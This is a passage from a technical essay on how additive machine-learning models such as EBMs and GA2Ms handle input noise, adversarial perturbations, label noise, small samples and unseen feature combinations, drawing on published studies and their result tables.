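| Wave that repeats every 0.31 standard deviations | 1 | 0.79 |

The products change roughly in proportion to their order, much as the theory of noise stability would suggest. But the step, which is perfectly additive and uses only one feature, changes five times as much as the product of five features. Only about 1.6% of cases cross the step, but their outputs change by 2, and squaring gives such large changes more weight. The wave, also perfectly additive, changes far more than the step.

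This matters for EBMs because their shape functions are step functions. The prediction stays the same unless an error moves the input across the edge of a step, which makes the prediction jump. Suppose a step function follows a straight line of slope 1, with steps 0.2 standard deviations wide. With errors of 0.05, its average absolute change equals the line's, but its average squared change is about 0.008, three times the line's. Narrower steps bring the squared change closer to the line's.

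Bagging reduces the EBM's jumps to some extent. According to *InterpretML* (2019), which presents the software that contains the EBM, the algorithm fits several versions of the model to different random samples of the data and averages them. The versions place their cuts at slightly different values, so the average tends to have more and smaller steps. GAMI-Net avoids jumps by using neural networks, which produce continuous curves where trees produce breaks. Hu and colleagues found that its estimated effects were smoother as a result, although a continuous curve can still be very steep.

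### A test on credit-card data

Prakash R and colleagues compared three models for predicting whether credit-card customers in Taiwan would default, using records from 2005. The features included the credit limit, age, sex, education and marital status, along with six months of bills, payments and repayment history. The models were logistic regression, an additive model whose curves are all straight lines; XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees; and a neural network. The researchers tuned each model for the best performance on separate validation data.

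The table shows each model's AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. It also shows ArPPV, which is how much the model's predictions move on average under small random noise. The researchers added noise only to the numeric features, with a budget of 5%, and the noise followed the correlations in the data. The adaptive version adds less noise where customers lie close together.

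| Model | AUC, training data | AUC, test data | ArPPV, equal noise | ArPPV, adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.753 | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| XGBoost | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.765 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

The additive model was the steadiest, as theory predicts. Under equal noise, XGBoost's predictions moved 23% more than the additive model's, and the neural network's moved 18% more. Noise that was independent across features moved all three models' predictions less (0.378 for the additive model, 0.456 for XGBoost and 0.426 for the neural network), but the ranking was the same. XGBoost also had the widest gap between training and test performance, a common sign of overfitting.

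When the researchers perturbed all the features and scored the predictions against the customers' actual outcomes, the AUC of XGBoost and of the neural network dropped more than that of logistic regression. But XGBoost kept the highest AUC under both equal and adaptive noise, and its AUC varied the least across 100 rounds of equal noise. The additive model degraded less but still performed worse than XGBoost, which is the pattern the sceptics describe.

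Noise in the categorical features reversed part of the steadiness ranking. Errors in a category such as education have no natural size, so Prakash R and colleagues treated two categories as close if their customers defaulted at similar rates. University graduates defaulted 23.5% of the time and people with a high-school education 25.6%, so a swap between those two counted as a small change. XGBoost had the lowest ArPPV at every level of this noise, followed by logistic regression. The neural network was the least steady because it relied more heavily on sex, education and marital status than the other models. When noise affected both numeric and categorical features, XGBoost became steadier than logistic regression as the noise increased. The researchers concluded that XGBoost was preferable.

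We can't tell from this result how an EBM or GAMI-Net would have done. Logistic regression fits only a straight line to each feature and leaves out interactions, and both limits may have contributed to its 3.3-point deficit in AUC. An EBM might have closed part of that gap, but it might also have lost some of logistic regression's steadiness under noise.

The researchers' search for the source of XGBoost's volatility gives some evidence for that second possibility. They perturbed one feature at a time with a budget of 2% and plotted how the average prediction depended on it. For one of the monthly bills, XGBoost's curve was jagged, and predictions rose and fell within very small ranges. The neural network's curve had a similar overall pattern but was smoother. For one of the monthly payments, XGBoost's curve had a sharp transition, which the researchers attributed partly to a proper response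 and partly to instability. They suggested forcing some curves to move in only one direction. Because these faults appeared in curves of a single feature, an EBM could have them too, since it also builds its curves from trees.

### Tests with more flexible additive models

Published noise tests of modern additive models are scarce. Sudjianto and colleagues include both the EBM and GAMI-Net in PiML, together with boosted trees of depth one and two, so anyone can run the comparison. Their paper describes the tests without reporting results. A tutorial for the software, PiML's *Build Robust Models with Monotonicity Constraints*, puts GAMI-Net through the robustness test on simulated credit applications. It compares three models:

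- boosted trees of depth two, with no constraint
- the same kind of trees, with the constraint that a higher account balance can never lower the predicted chance of approval
- GAMI-Net with the same constraint

All three models are GA2Ms, so the comparison is about the shape of their curves and includes no black-box model. The models also differ in how much they rely on the balance, whose own curve carries 16.8% of the total importance in the unconstrained trees, 32.5% in the constrained trees and 11.2% in GAMI-Net. Errors in the balance could therefore affect the three models quite differently, even though their interaction order is the same.

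*How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024) helps separate readability from additivity because it tests a single decision tree, which people can read but which is not additive. At a perturbation of 10% in the test data, the tree's accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.57, and a neural network's fell from 0.74 to 0.57. The accuracy of LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, fell only from 0.76 to 0.74, and that of a model that copies the outcomes of the most similar known cases fell from 0.71 to 0.69.

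Noise probably hurts a single readable tree because each prediction depends on one chain of yes-or-no questions, so a value just on the wrong side of a cut can send a case to a completely different leaf. Boosted trees such as LightGBM spread each prediction over many small contributions, as do EBMs, so crossing one cut changes only a few of them.

### The largest possible change

Random errors partly cancel out, but someone who wants to fool a model can choose the errors that do the most damage. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial, and a cautious user may want to know how harmful they could be. Researchers commonly limit these inputs by letting each feature change by at most ε, which keeps the altered input inside a small box around the original.

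For a purely additive score F, the worst case is easy to find. Each feature appears in only one curve, so the attacker's choice for one feature has no effect on the best choice for another:

largest F(x + δ) = Σⱼ largest fⱼ(xⱼ + δⱼ), with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

When each input can vary within a fixed range, the highest output of an additive model is the sum of the highest points on its curves within those ranges. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this property for boosted stumps, an additive model made of trees of depth one. Each curve is a series of steps, so a program only has to check the steps within range. The running time grows as T log T for a model with T stumps, so the exact answer can be computed even for large models.

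For deeper trees, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst case for each tree separately and add the results. This gives a safe bound, but it can be too pessimistic, because the worst case for one tree may require a high value of a feature and the worst case for another a low value of the same feature.

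This difficulty arises in GA2Ms as soon as pairs share features. Take −x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ − x₁x₃, with each feature between −1 and 1. Any one term can reach 1, if one of its features is 1 and the other is −1, so adding the separate maxima gives 3. But three numbers cannot all have opposite signs from one another, and the true maximum is 1. If no two pairs share a feature, the problem still splits into small parts, each with one or two features. With many overlapping pairs, finding the maximum is NP-hard in general.

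A worst case that is easy to compute can still be large. Consider a linear model with 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1. If every feature changes by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε. An attacker who chooses every direction can move it by 100 × 0.1ε = 10ε. The small changes accumulate because the model is additive, even though it has no interactions.

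In experiments by Andriushchenko and Hein, the additive form gave little protection by itself. They measured robust test error, the share of test cases that a model gets wrong or would get wrong after some allowed change. The table gives this error, in percent, for their three tabular datasets, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The trees had a depth of four. Robust training chooses cuts and leaf values to reduce the loss under the worst allowed change or, for trees, an upper bound on that loss.

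| Dataset | Largest change ε | Stumps, normal training | Trees, normal training | Stumps, robust training | Trees, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 10.9 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 54.5 | 55.2 | 31.8 | 35.7 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 42.8 | 37.6 | 22.6 | 21.3 |

On the breast-cancer data, the additive model misclassified only 2.9% of the unaltered cases, but an attacker could have made it misclassify nearly all of them. Across all eight datasets, including five image datasets, stumps had a higher robust error than trees on six when both were trained normally. After robust training, the trees did better on every dataset except diabetes.

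The training method made much more difference than the interaction order. It also raised the error on unaltered cases in the RNA data, from 4.7% to 11.2% for stumps and from 3.4% to 6.9% for trees.

The positions of the cuts help explain these results. In one image task, telling handwritten twos from sixes, over 80% of the pixel values were exactly 0 or 1. Normally trained trees often placed their cuts very close to 0 or 1, so a slight change in shade could move a pixel across a cut. With robust training, almost all the cuts lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and most of the allowed changes were too small to move a pixel across one. An additive model can also have well-placed or badly placed cuts.

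Flat stairs can also make a fragile model look robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested cybersecurity classifiers with an attack called ZOO, which makes tiny changes to the inputs to estimate which direction worsens the prediction. XGBoost's accuracy barely fell, even when the attack could make larger changes, because its predictions are constant within a leaf. The attack therefore usually measured a slope of zero and had no direction to follow. The paper treats this apparent robustness as an artefact and recommends a comparison under a different attack, the Square Attack. EBMs have flat stairs too, so a test that relies on slopes could also overstate their robustness. The exact calculation avoids this problem for an EBM without pairs.

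### Interaction order in image classifiers

Some research does connect adversarial attacks with interactions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, examined neural networks that classify images. They measured how much two pixels, i and j, reinforce each other while a set S of other pixels is visible and the rest are masked with average values:

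Δ(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

Here v is the network's output. The researchers averaged this over all sets S with m pixels and called the result the interaction of order m. They found, and partly proved, that attacks mainly disturb high-order interactions, while low-order ones are fairly stable. In networks trained on adversarial examples, the high-order interactions were much more robust. These networks also had more low-order interactions specific to one category, such as a pattern on the head of one bird species.

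This finding doesn't directly support additive models, because Ren and colleagues' order m is the number of other pixels in view, not the number of features that act jointly. In a GA2M, for example, the contribution of a pair does not depend on any other pixel, so Δ is the same for every set S, and the pair would show up equally at every order. The finding that high orders are fragile therefore doesn't imply that pairs are safe or that components that combine five features are dangerous.

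The analysis also leaves out the effects of single pixels, on the grounds that one pixel usually matters very little. In a purely additive model, Δ is always zero, so an attacker can exploit only those single-feature effects. These effects are hard to ignore in a table with 20 columns, where one feature, such as a missed payment, may decide the outcome.

Ren and colleagues also mention a rival explanation from Goodfellow and co-authors, who had earlier traced adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks. On that account, an attack works by adding up many small changes that all push in the same direction, as in the linear model with 100 features, and it needs no interactions.

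## Do additive models learn better from noisy or scarce data?

A wrong input to a trained model causes one bad prediction, but a model may learn errors in its training data and repeat them in later cases. Additive models have fewer ways to learn such errors, so they ought to do well when outcomes are noisy or cases are few. But they also can't learn real interactions, and black-box models have other protections against noise.

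### Fewer functions, less room for chance

The lender with 10,000 past loans and ten bands per feature might use ten features to predict how much money it will lose on each loan. The losses vary by chance with variance σ². Least squares, the standard fitting method, estimates a value for each band, and the chance variation makes each estimate slightly wrong. With m values and n loans, this adds σ²·m/n to the average squared error of the predictions for those loans.

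An additive model has 91 values to estimate: a constant and nine for each feature, since a feature's ten bands must average to zero. Including all 45 pairs of features adds 45 × 81 = 3,645 values. Noise adds more error when a model has more values to estimate, so it adds 0.009σ² to the error of the additive model and 0.37σ² to that of the model with all pairs. Including the 120 possible triples would add another 87,480 values, far more than there are loans.

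Statisticians call this cost variance. The cost of leaving out something real is called bias. A single pair costs 81σ²/n in variance if the lender includes it, and its own variance v in bias if the lender leaves it out. Leaving it out is better when

v < 81σ²/n

With 10,000 loans, that holds for interactions smaller than 0.8% of the noise variance, and with 1,000 loans the threshold is 8%. Doubling the noise variance raises the threshold as much as halving the number of loans. Noisy or scarce training data is a much better reason to use additive models than input errors at prediction time, when omitting a real pairwise interaction helps only if the inputs are very noisy.

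### How fast each kind of model can learn

Smooth curves make better use of the data than crude bands do. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) gives the best rate that any method can guarantee for learning an unrestricted function of d features from n cases. If the function has s derivatives, the typical error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)) as n grows, so learning is much slower with more features.

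An additive model escapes this. Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, proves that it can learn at the rate for a single feature, however many features it has. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, extends the result to sums of functions that each use at most d features. For twice-differentiable functions, s is 2, and squaring the rate gives

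average squared error ≈ C · n^(−4/(4+d))

The table sets the constant C to 1 and uses ten features and 10,000 cases.

| Model | d | Squared error | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 0.0006 | 2.4 times as many cases |
| Additive with pairs | 2 | 0.002 | 2.8 times as many |
| Unrestricted | 10 | 0.07 | 11 times as many |

By the same formula, the unrestricted model would need about 160 billion cases to reach 0.0006. These figures are rough, because C depends on the noise and the functions, and differs from row to row.

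The figures also assume that the true function has the form in question. In the 1985 paper, the error of an additive model is its distance from the closest additive approximation to the truth. If the true function includes interactions with variance B, the model's distance from the truth levels off at B, however much data there is. With C at 1, B has to be below about 0.07 for an additive model to beat the unrestricted one with 10,000 cases, and below 0.02 with a million. The additive model's advantage is therefore largest in small samples, and more data can reverse it.

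Another reason not to take the last row too literally is that it describes the hardest functions in a very large class. A black-box model may learn an easier function much faster.

### From noisy labels to simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) make a different argument in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, one that also takes account of what analysts do. It concerns label noise in yes-or-no outcomes, and they cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy. The argument has four steps.

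**Noise makes a model's errors more variable.** Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of cases, and we flip 20% of the labels at random. Its measured error is then 26%, which consists of the 8% of all cases where the model is wrong and the label is unchanged, plus the 18% where the model is right but the label is flipped. If we score each case as 1 when the model appears wrong and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that this variance always rises with the share of flipped labels, as long as the model does better than guessing.

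**Training error becomes a poorer guide.** With probability 1 − δ, the true error L of every near-best model exceeds its training error L̂ by at most

L − L̂ ≤ (2/3n) · ln(M/δ) + √[(2V/n) · ln(M/δ)]

where M is the number of near-best models and V is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 cases, 50,000 such models and δ = 5%, the limit rises from 5.9 percentage points to 8.2 when V rises from 0.09 to 0.19. The actual gap may be much smaller.

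Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest, reveals the gap between training and test performance. The analyst then chooses a simpler model. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step by flipping labels in four real datasets and letting cross-validation choose the depth of a decision tree. The best depth decreased as the noise increased, and so did the best number of trees for boosted trees.

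**Good models are more common in simpler classes.** The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in a class whose training error is within a small margin θ of the best. It is named after the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models describing the data about equally well. Across 19 datasets, the ratio was higher for shallow trees than for deep ones, and higher for linear models with fewer features than for those with more. Semenova and colleagues also prove this for trees with yes-or-no features, provided that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more examples correctly than incorrectly and that some features are too weak to make a good tree without the others.

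If so many models are good, an even simpler one may be among them. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this is true. The main condition, as *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes it, is that simpler functions can represent the more complex ones well enough. For additive models, this again means assuming that the interactions they leave out are small. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports large sets of good models for most real tabular datasets, but notes that datasets with very few are easy to construct.

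The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because the ratio only compares a model with the best one in its own class. The ratio would be 1 even if every model in the class were equally useless. The third step is what makes a simple model competitive with a complex one, and only where cross-validation favours the simple model.

Label noise can also make a simple model look better than it is. Suppose a complex model misclassifies 10% of borrowers and a simpler one misclassifies 12%. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the measured error rates become 26% and 27.2%, and the complex model's lead shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. If the flips are clerical errors, the complex model is still right about two more borrowers in every hundred. But if they reflect real chance, such as a borrower falling ill, its actual advantage is only 1.2 points.

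In another experiment, on 12 datasets, Semenova and colleagues flipped up to a quarter of the labels and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. In most datasets, their predictions also differed on more cases. An analyst with noisy data therefore has more simple models to choose from, but the choice affects the prediction for more cases.

These experiments compare trees with other trees and linear models with other linear models. Semenova and colleagues say their results extend to additive models, which are linear models in transformed features, but they did not compare an additive model with a tuned black-box model.

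### Training error and test error

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) do make that comparison in their simulations at Wells Fargo. *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models* reports errors on both the training data and new cases. They tested XGBoost against the EBM, GAMI-Net and their own GA2M, now called GAMI-Lin-T. GAMI-Lin-T boosts trees as the EBM does, but fits a line or a smooth curve in each leaf instead of a constant. It also alternates between fitting single features and pairs, so it can correct its earlier curves.

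The simulated data had 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. The noise had a variance of 0.25. The table gives mean squared errors for two of the four functions, with 25,000 training cases and uncorrelated features.

| Function | Model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairwise interactions | XGBoost | 0.170 | 0.480 | 0.310 |
| | EBM | 0.187 | 0.318 | 0.131 |
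| | GAMI-Net | 0.244 | 0.279 | 0.035 |
| | GAMI-Lin-T | 0.234 | 0.288 | 0.054 |
| Includes two three-way interactions | XGBoost | 0.303 | 0.479 | 0.176 |
| | EBM | 0.522 | 0.690 | 0.168 |
| | GAMI-Net | 0.548 | 0.582 | 0.034 |
| | GAMI-Lin-T | 0.527 | 0.614 | 0.087 |

A model that had learned the first function exactly would have a training error of about 0.25. XGBoost's was 0.170, so it had fitted a good deal of noise. The EBM had too, even though it is a GA2M. GAMI-Net hardly overfitted, probably because its curves are smooth.

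On the second function, GAMI-Net again had by far the smallest gap, but XGBoost made better predictions. The GA2Ms made errors even on the training data because they could not represent the three-way interactions. A small gap shows that a model has learned little noise, but the model may also have missed much of the signal.

More data helped every model. Hu and colleagues later repeated the test on ten random splits of the data. On the first function, a tenfold increase in data cut the GA2Ms' test error, excluding the unavoidable 0.25, by a factor of more than five, compared with the 4.6 that Stone's rate for pairs predicts. XGBoost's fell by a factor of 2.8, compared with the 1.9 that the rate for an unrestricted function of ten features suggests.

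For the function with 45 interactions, the researchers gave the GA2Ms an advantage by setting the number of pairs to 45, which no analyst would know in practice. They gave XGBoost no equivalent information.

Correlated features changed the ranking. When the correlation between the relevant features was 0.5, the EBM's test error on the first function rose to 0.900, compared with 0.629 for XGBoost and 0.287 for GAMI-Net. Overfitting explains only part of the EBM's error, since its training error was already 0.604. The EBM never revises its single-feature curves, so when they absorb part of an interaction, the pairwise terms can't fully correct the error. On the function with three-way interactions, correlation helped the other two GA2Ms because their curves and pairwise terms could then capture part of those interactions. GAMI-Net's error on that function was 0.369, compared with 0.581 for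 XGBoost.

The same functions with yes-or-no outcomes come closest to a test of label noise. Hu and colleagues turned each function into a probability and drew the outcome at random, so chance played a larger part. Most of the differences between models then disappeared. With 25,000 training cases and uncorrelated features, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.889 on the first function, and the GA2Ms had between 0.888 and 0.892. On the function with three-way interactions, where XGBoost had been clearly ahead, XGBoost and the EBM both had an AUC of 0.909, and GAMI-Net reached 0.916. With ten times the data, XGBoost was slightly ahead again, at 0.916 against 0.911 to 0.915. AUC and squared error are different scales, but the pattern fits the argument that when data are noisy, modelling a real high-order interaction helps only if there are many training cases. The noise also removed most of the GA2Ms' lead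 on the other functions.

The mortgage records have noisy outcomes as well, but half a million of them were available for training.

| Model | AUC, training data | AUC, test data | Test AUC, average of ten splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.906 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| GAMI-Lin-T | 0.869 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| EBM | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.853 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.850 |

XGBoost overfitted most but still performed slightly better than the other models on average. The result was similar on the bicycle rental data. XGBoost's squared error nearly doubled from 0.055 on the training data to 0.099 on the test data, but it was still lower than the GA2Ms' errors, which ranged from 0.103 to 0.119.

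Additive models don't always do better on small samples either. Park and colleagues compared additive models with XGBoost and a neural network on nine datasets, the two smallest of which had about 4,000 cases each. On one of these, wine ratings, XGBoost had a typical error of 0.635 and the best GA2M 0.702. On the other, the age of abalone (a kind of sea snail), the neural network had an error of 2.071, the best GA2M 2.087 and XGBoost 2.164. Those differences are no larger than the variation between random splits of the data.

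### Outliers

A few extreme values can do more damage than a lot of ordinary noise. Park and colleagues designed their additive model, ANOVA-TPNN, partly to address this. It builds each curve from S-shaped steps, which level off at both ends. For a pair of features, it multiplies the steps for one by those for the other. This keeps an input's contribution within limits, however extreme the input is.

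On Californian house prices, ANOVA-TPNN had a typical error of 0.614 without terms for pairs of features, compared with 0.636 for an additive model made of splines. When pairs were included, ANOVA-TPNN's error fell to 0.512, while the spline model's rose to 1.326 and varied enormously from one random split of the data to the next.

Park and colleagues traced the problem in the version without pairs to individual cases. One district in the test data had an average of 1,243 people per household, far outside the range of the training data. The spline continued as a straight line beyond that range, and this one feature lowered the prediction by 13.8. The model predicted a house price of about −10, but the actual price was about 1.3 (in units of $100,000).

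Both models in this comparison are additive, and they differ in how their curves behave at the edges. An additive form keeps an extreme value in one feature from distorting the contributions of the others, but a single contribution can still ruin a prediction. Trees also level off beyond the training data. XGBoost, a black-box model made of trees, had an error of 0.452 on the same house prices, lower than either additive model's.

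The extreme values here were in the inputs. Extreme outcomes are usually handled by changing the loss, the formula that scores errors during training. Squared error counts an error of 10 a hundred times as heavily as an error of 1, so one wrong record can pull a whole curve towards it. Absolute error counts the larger error only ten times as heavily. Semenova and colleagues similarly warn that, under the exponential loss used in some classifiers, a single misclassified outlier could determine which models count as good. Additive and black-box models can both use a loss that is less sensitive to outliers, so this remedy gives neither an advantage.

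### Additivity or regularisation

Regularisation is anything that discourages a model from fitting complicated patterns. Banning interactions is one form. Others include penalties on large weights, early stopping and dropout, all of which work in black-box models. If they prevent a model from fitting noise as well as a ban on interactions does, the model doesn't need to be additive to get that benefit.

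Lengerich and colleagues generated 1,500 cases with 25 random features and an outcome unrelated to any of them, so any effect a neural network learned from the data was spurious. They then trained boosted trees of increasing depth, starting at one, to imitate the network, and measured how much more of its predictions each added depth explained. Dropout reduced the spurious effects overall, and the high-order ones most.

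Dropout only slows the learning of four-way interactions, whereas a GA2M excludes them. Among 25 features, there are 300 possible pairs and 12,650 possible groups of four. At a dropout rate of 50%, the network learns a four-way interaction a quarter as fast as a pairwise one, but there are 42 times as many four-way interactions to find.

The other methods were less selective. A penalty on large weights had only a modest effect on interactions, and when Lengerich and colleagues made it strong enough to have a larger effect, the networks learned only a constant. Early stopping helped because networks tend to learn simple effects first. It worked best with dropout, which delays the high-order effects further. With little dropout, networks trained for a long time overfitted heavily, mainly through high-order interactions.

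Dropout on the inputs shares a drawback with the additive form, because it weakens real interactions as well as spurious ones. More data can't undo this, although it can undo the effect of a penalty on weights.

In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, boosted trees of depth two beat those of depth five. Tree depth seems to offer a cleaner test because it can change while the rest of the software stays the same, but it affects two things at once. Deeper trees can combine more features, and they can also fit finer detail within a single feature, since a tree of depth five can have 32 leaves and a tree of depth two only four. The experiment can't tell us which of these made the deeper trees do worse.

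The results for XGBoost raise the same doubt. Hu and colleagues tuned its tree depth, and could have selected a depth of two, which would have made it a GA2M. They expected it to match the other models on functions with no interactions beyond pairs, and were surprised when it did much worse. Either the tuning selected deeper trees, or something other than interaction order hurt XGBoost's performance.

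Tuning itself requires data, so a fixed restriction may help most when data is scarce. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 validation cases has a standard error of 4 percentage points. An analyst with so few cases, perhaps from a small hospital, can't reliably tell whether depth two or depth five is better, or how much dropout to use. An analyst who decides on an additive model beforehand doesn't have to make that choice from the data. With 10,000 validation cases, the standard error falls to 0.4 points, and the analyst can usually tell whether the interactions are worth keeping.

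## Can additive models predict for combinations or values they have never seen?

A lender that validates a model on 10,000 cases still hasn't tested it on combinations of features that never occur among them. An additive model makes a definite prediction for such a combination, because it learns what each feature contributes and can add contributions that have never appeared together. The prediction is good if the features' effects are in fact additive. For a value outside a feature's training range, such as an income higher than any on record, the additive form does not help, and the prediction depends on how the model extends that feature's curve beyond the data.

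### Filling an empty cell

Suppose a bank has always turned away applicants who have both a poor credit record and a small deposit. Its past loans give it three default rates out of four:

| | Large deposit | Small deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit | 2% | 4% |
| Poor credit | 6% | ? |

Code the safer value of each feature as 0 and the riskier one as 1, so that f(1,0) is the default rate for poor credit and a large deposit. If the two effects add up, the rate in the empty cell is

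f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 6% + 4% − 2% = 8%

The error is the true rate minus this prediction, or

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which is exactly the interaction between the two features. If the true rate is 15%, the interaction is 7 percentage points, and so is the error. The bank can't estimate it from the other three cells, however many loans they contain. Chance errors in the three known rates also carry over. If they are independent and equally large, the typical error they cause in the fourth cell is √3, or about 1.7, times as large as in any one of the others.

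The prediction also depends on the scale on which the effects add up. On the usual log-odds scale, poor credit multiplies the odds of default by 3.1 and a small deposit doubles them, which gives 11.5% for the empty cell instead of 8%. Both versions fit the three known rates perfectly, so choosing a link function means making an assumption about the missing rate.

Black-box models differ in what they predict for the fourth cell. A decision tree that splits on credit first will group the new applicant with everyone else who has poor credit and predict 6%. One that splits on the deposit first will predict 4%. A random forest averages such trees, so it can't predict more than 6% here, although both features point to a higher risk. A neural network can match the three known rates and predict any rate for the fourth. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*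 (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a trained model tends to repeat outputs from its training data when the correct output is new.

### Larger tables

With ten bands for each of two features, the table has 100 cells, but an additive function has only 19 unknown values: a constant and nine for each feature. The right 19 cells can therefore determine the other 81. Whether the known cells are enough depends on a graph in which each row and each column is a point, and a line joins a row and a column whenever the bank has loans in the cell they share. If the lines connect all the points into a single network, the bank can work out every empty cell by adding and subtracting known ones. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) attributes this condition to Dong and Ma (2022), *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*.

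Now suppose the bank has made only small loans to young people and only large loans to older people. The graph then falls into two separate parts. Raising the effect of being older by any amount c and lowering the effect of a large loan by the same c would leave the model's predictions for all past loans unchanged, but would lower its prediction for a young person with a large loan by c. The data can't determine c, even if the true function is additive.

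Such gaps are unlikely when the observed cells are a random selection. For m features with d values each, *Compositional Risk Minimization* proves that a random sample of about md + d log d cells, up to a constant factor, is enough to fill in all dᵐ cells. Five features with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, and the formula gives about 73 before the constant factor. The result assumes an exactly additive function and noise-free outcomes in the observed cells.

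### The theorem of Dong and Ma

Dong and Ma also prove a more general theorem, for data in which the features may occur in quite different combinations after a shift. A model that is accurate on average on the training distribution will then be accurate on average on the new one, under three conditions:

- The true function and the model are both sums of functions of separate features, or of separate groups of features. These functions can have any shape.
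- Each feature, or group of features, has nearly the same distribution as before. (Statisticians call these the marginal distributions.)
- The covariance matrix of the features is well-conditioned. For standardised features, this means that no weighted combination of them is nearly constant in the training data.

A simple case shows why such a result is possible. Let e(x) be the model's prediction minus the truth. Both are additive, so the error is additive too:

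e(x) = e₁(x₁) + e₂(x₂) + … + eₚ(xₚ)

To keep the formulas short, let each eⱼ average to zero, and let the marginal distributions stay exactly the same.

- Training makes the average of e² small.
- The separate errors could still be large if they cancelled out in the training data. The covariance condition limits this. It ensures that the average of e² is at least λ times the sum of the averages of the eⱼ², for some λ that is not too close to zero.
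- Each eⱼ depends on one feature, and that feature's distribution hasn't changed. The average of eⱼ² is therefore the same in the new data, whatever combinations occur there.
- The square of a sum of p numbers is at most p times the sum of their squares.

Together, these steps give

average of e² in new data ≤ (p/λ) · average of e² in training data

For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, λ equals 1 − |ρ|. The squared error can grow by a factor of up to 2 if the features were uncorrelated in training, 20 if their correlation was 0.9, and 200 if it was 0.99.

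Strongly correlated features can cause large errors on new combinations of values because the training data don't clearly show which feature matters. Suppose a lender has credit scores from two agencies that usually agree, and the model's weight is too high by a on the first score and too low by a on the second. If the scores are standardised and have correlation ρ, the model's error is a(x₁ − x₂), and its average squared error is 2a²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.2a². Among new applicants whose two scores are unrelated, it is 2a², ten times as much.

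Low correlation between features isn't always enough when the curves can have any shape. If x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ always equals x₁², the two features are uncorrelated. But a model can swap the curve x₁² for the line x₂ without changing any prediction on the training data. Except in special cases such as normally distributed features, transformed versions of the features must also have low correlation.

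If the marginal distributions change, errors in some parts of a curve count for more. If 1% of a bank's past borrowers were under 21 but 20% of its new applicants are, the age curve's error in that range has 20 times the weight it had in training. The curve is probably also inaccurate there because the bank had so few cases. If no past borrower was under 21, the error there could be arbitrarily large. For a correct additive model with one simple and one complex part, *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) finds that the error is more sensitive to a change in the complex part's inputs than to a change in which inputs occur together. If a model has a straight line for income and a complicated function for location, a new mix of locations should therefore affect the error more than new pairings of incomes and locations.

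Without the first condition, the argument fails. If the true function contains the product x₁x₂ and at least one of the two features is always zero in the training data, the product is always zero too, and no method can learn it from that data. An additive model then leaves it out whenever both features are nonzero. If the features are correlated instead, the curves may absorb part of the product, which causes other problems when the correlation changes.

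Dong and Ma point out that black-box models as simple as a two-layer neural network have no such guarantee, because two networks can make the same predictions everywhere on the training distribution and very different ones outside it. The usual guarantee for covariate shift applies to any kind of model, but it multiplies the error by the largest factor by which any combination has become more frequent, which is infinite for a combination that never occurred before. Dong and Ma believe their result is the first to go beyond both linear models and this older guarantee, though they call their assumptions stylised. Their theorem also limits only the average error, so the error for a particular applicant could still be large.

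The theorem allows functions of groups of features, so it also covers some models with pairs, provided the distribution of each pair stays about the same. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes a task in which one feature, the context, determines which of two other features matters. In lending, for example, turnover might predict default on business loans and salary might predict default on personal loans. A plain additive model can't switch between the two, but a GA2M can, with one function for loan type and turnover and another for loan type and salary. It can then handle a new combination of turnover and salary, as long as each has occurred with that type of loan. If the bank introduces a second kind of business loan and has seen it only with low turnover, the GA2M can't apply what it learned from the first kind,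 because it doesn't represent the similarity between the two kinds.

### Experiments that change one feature at a time

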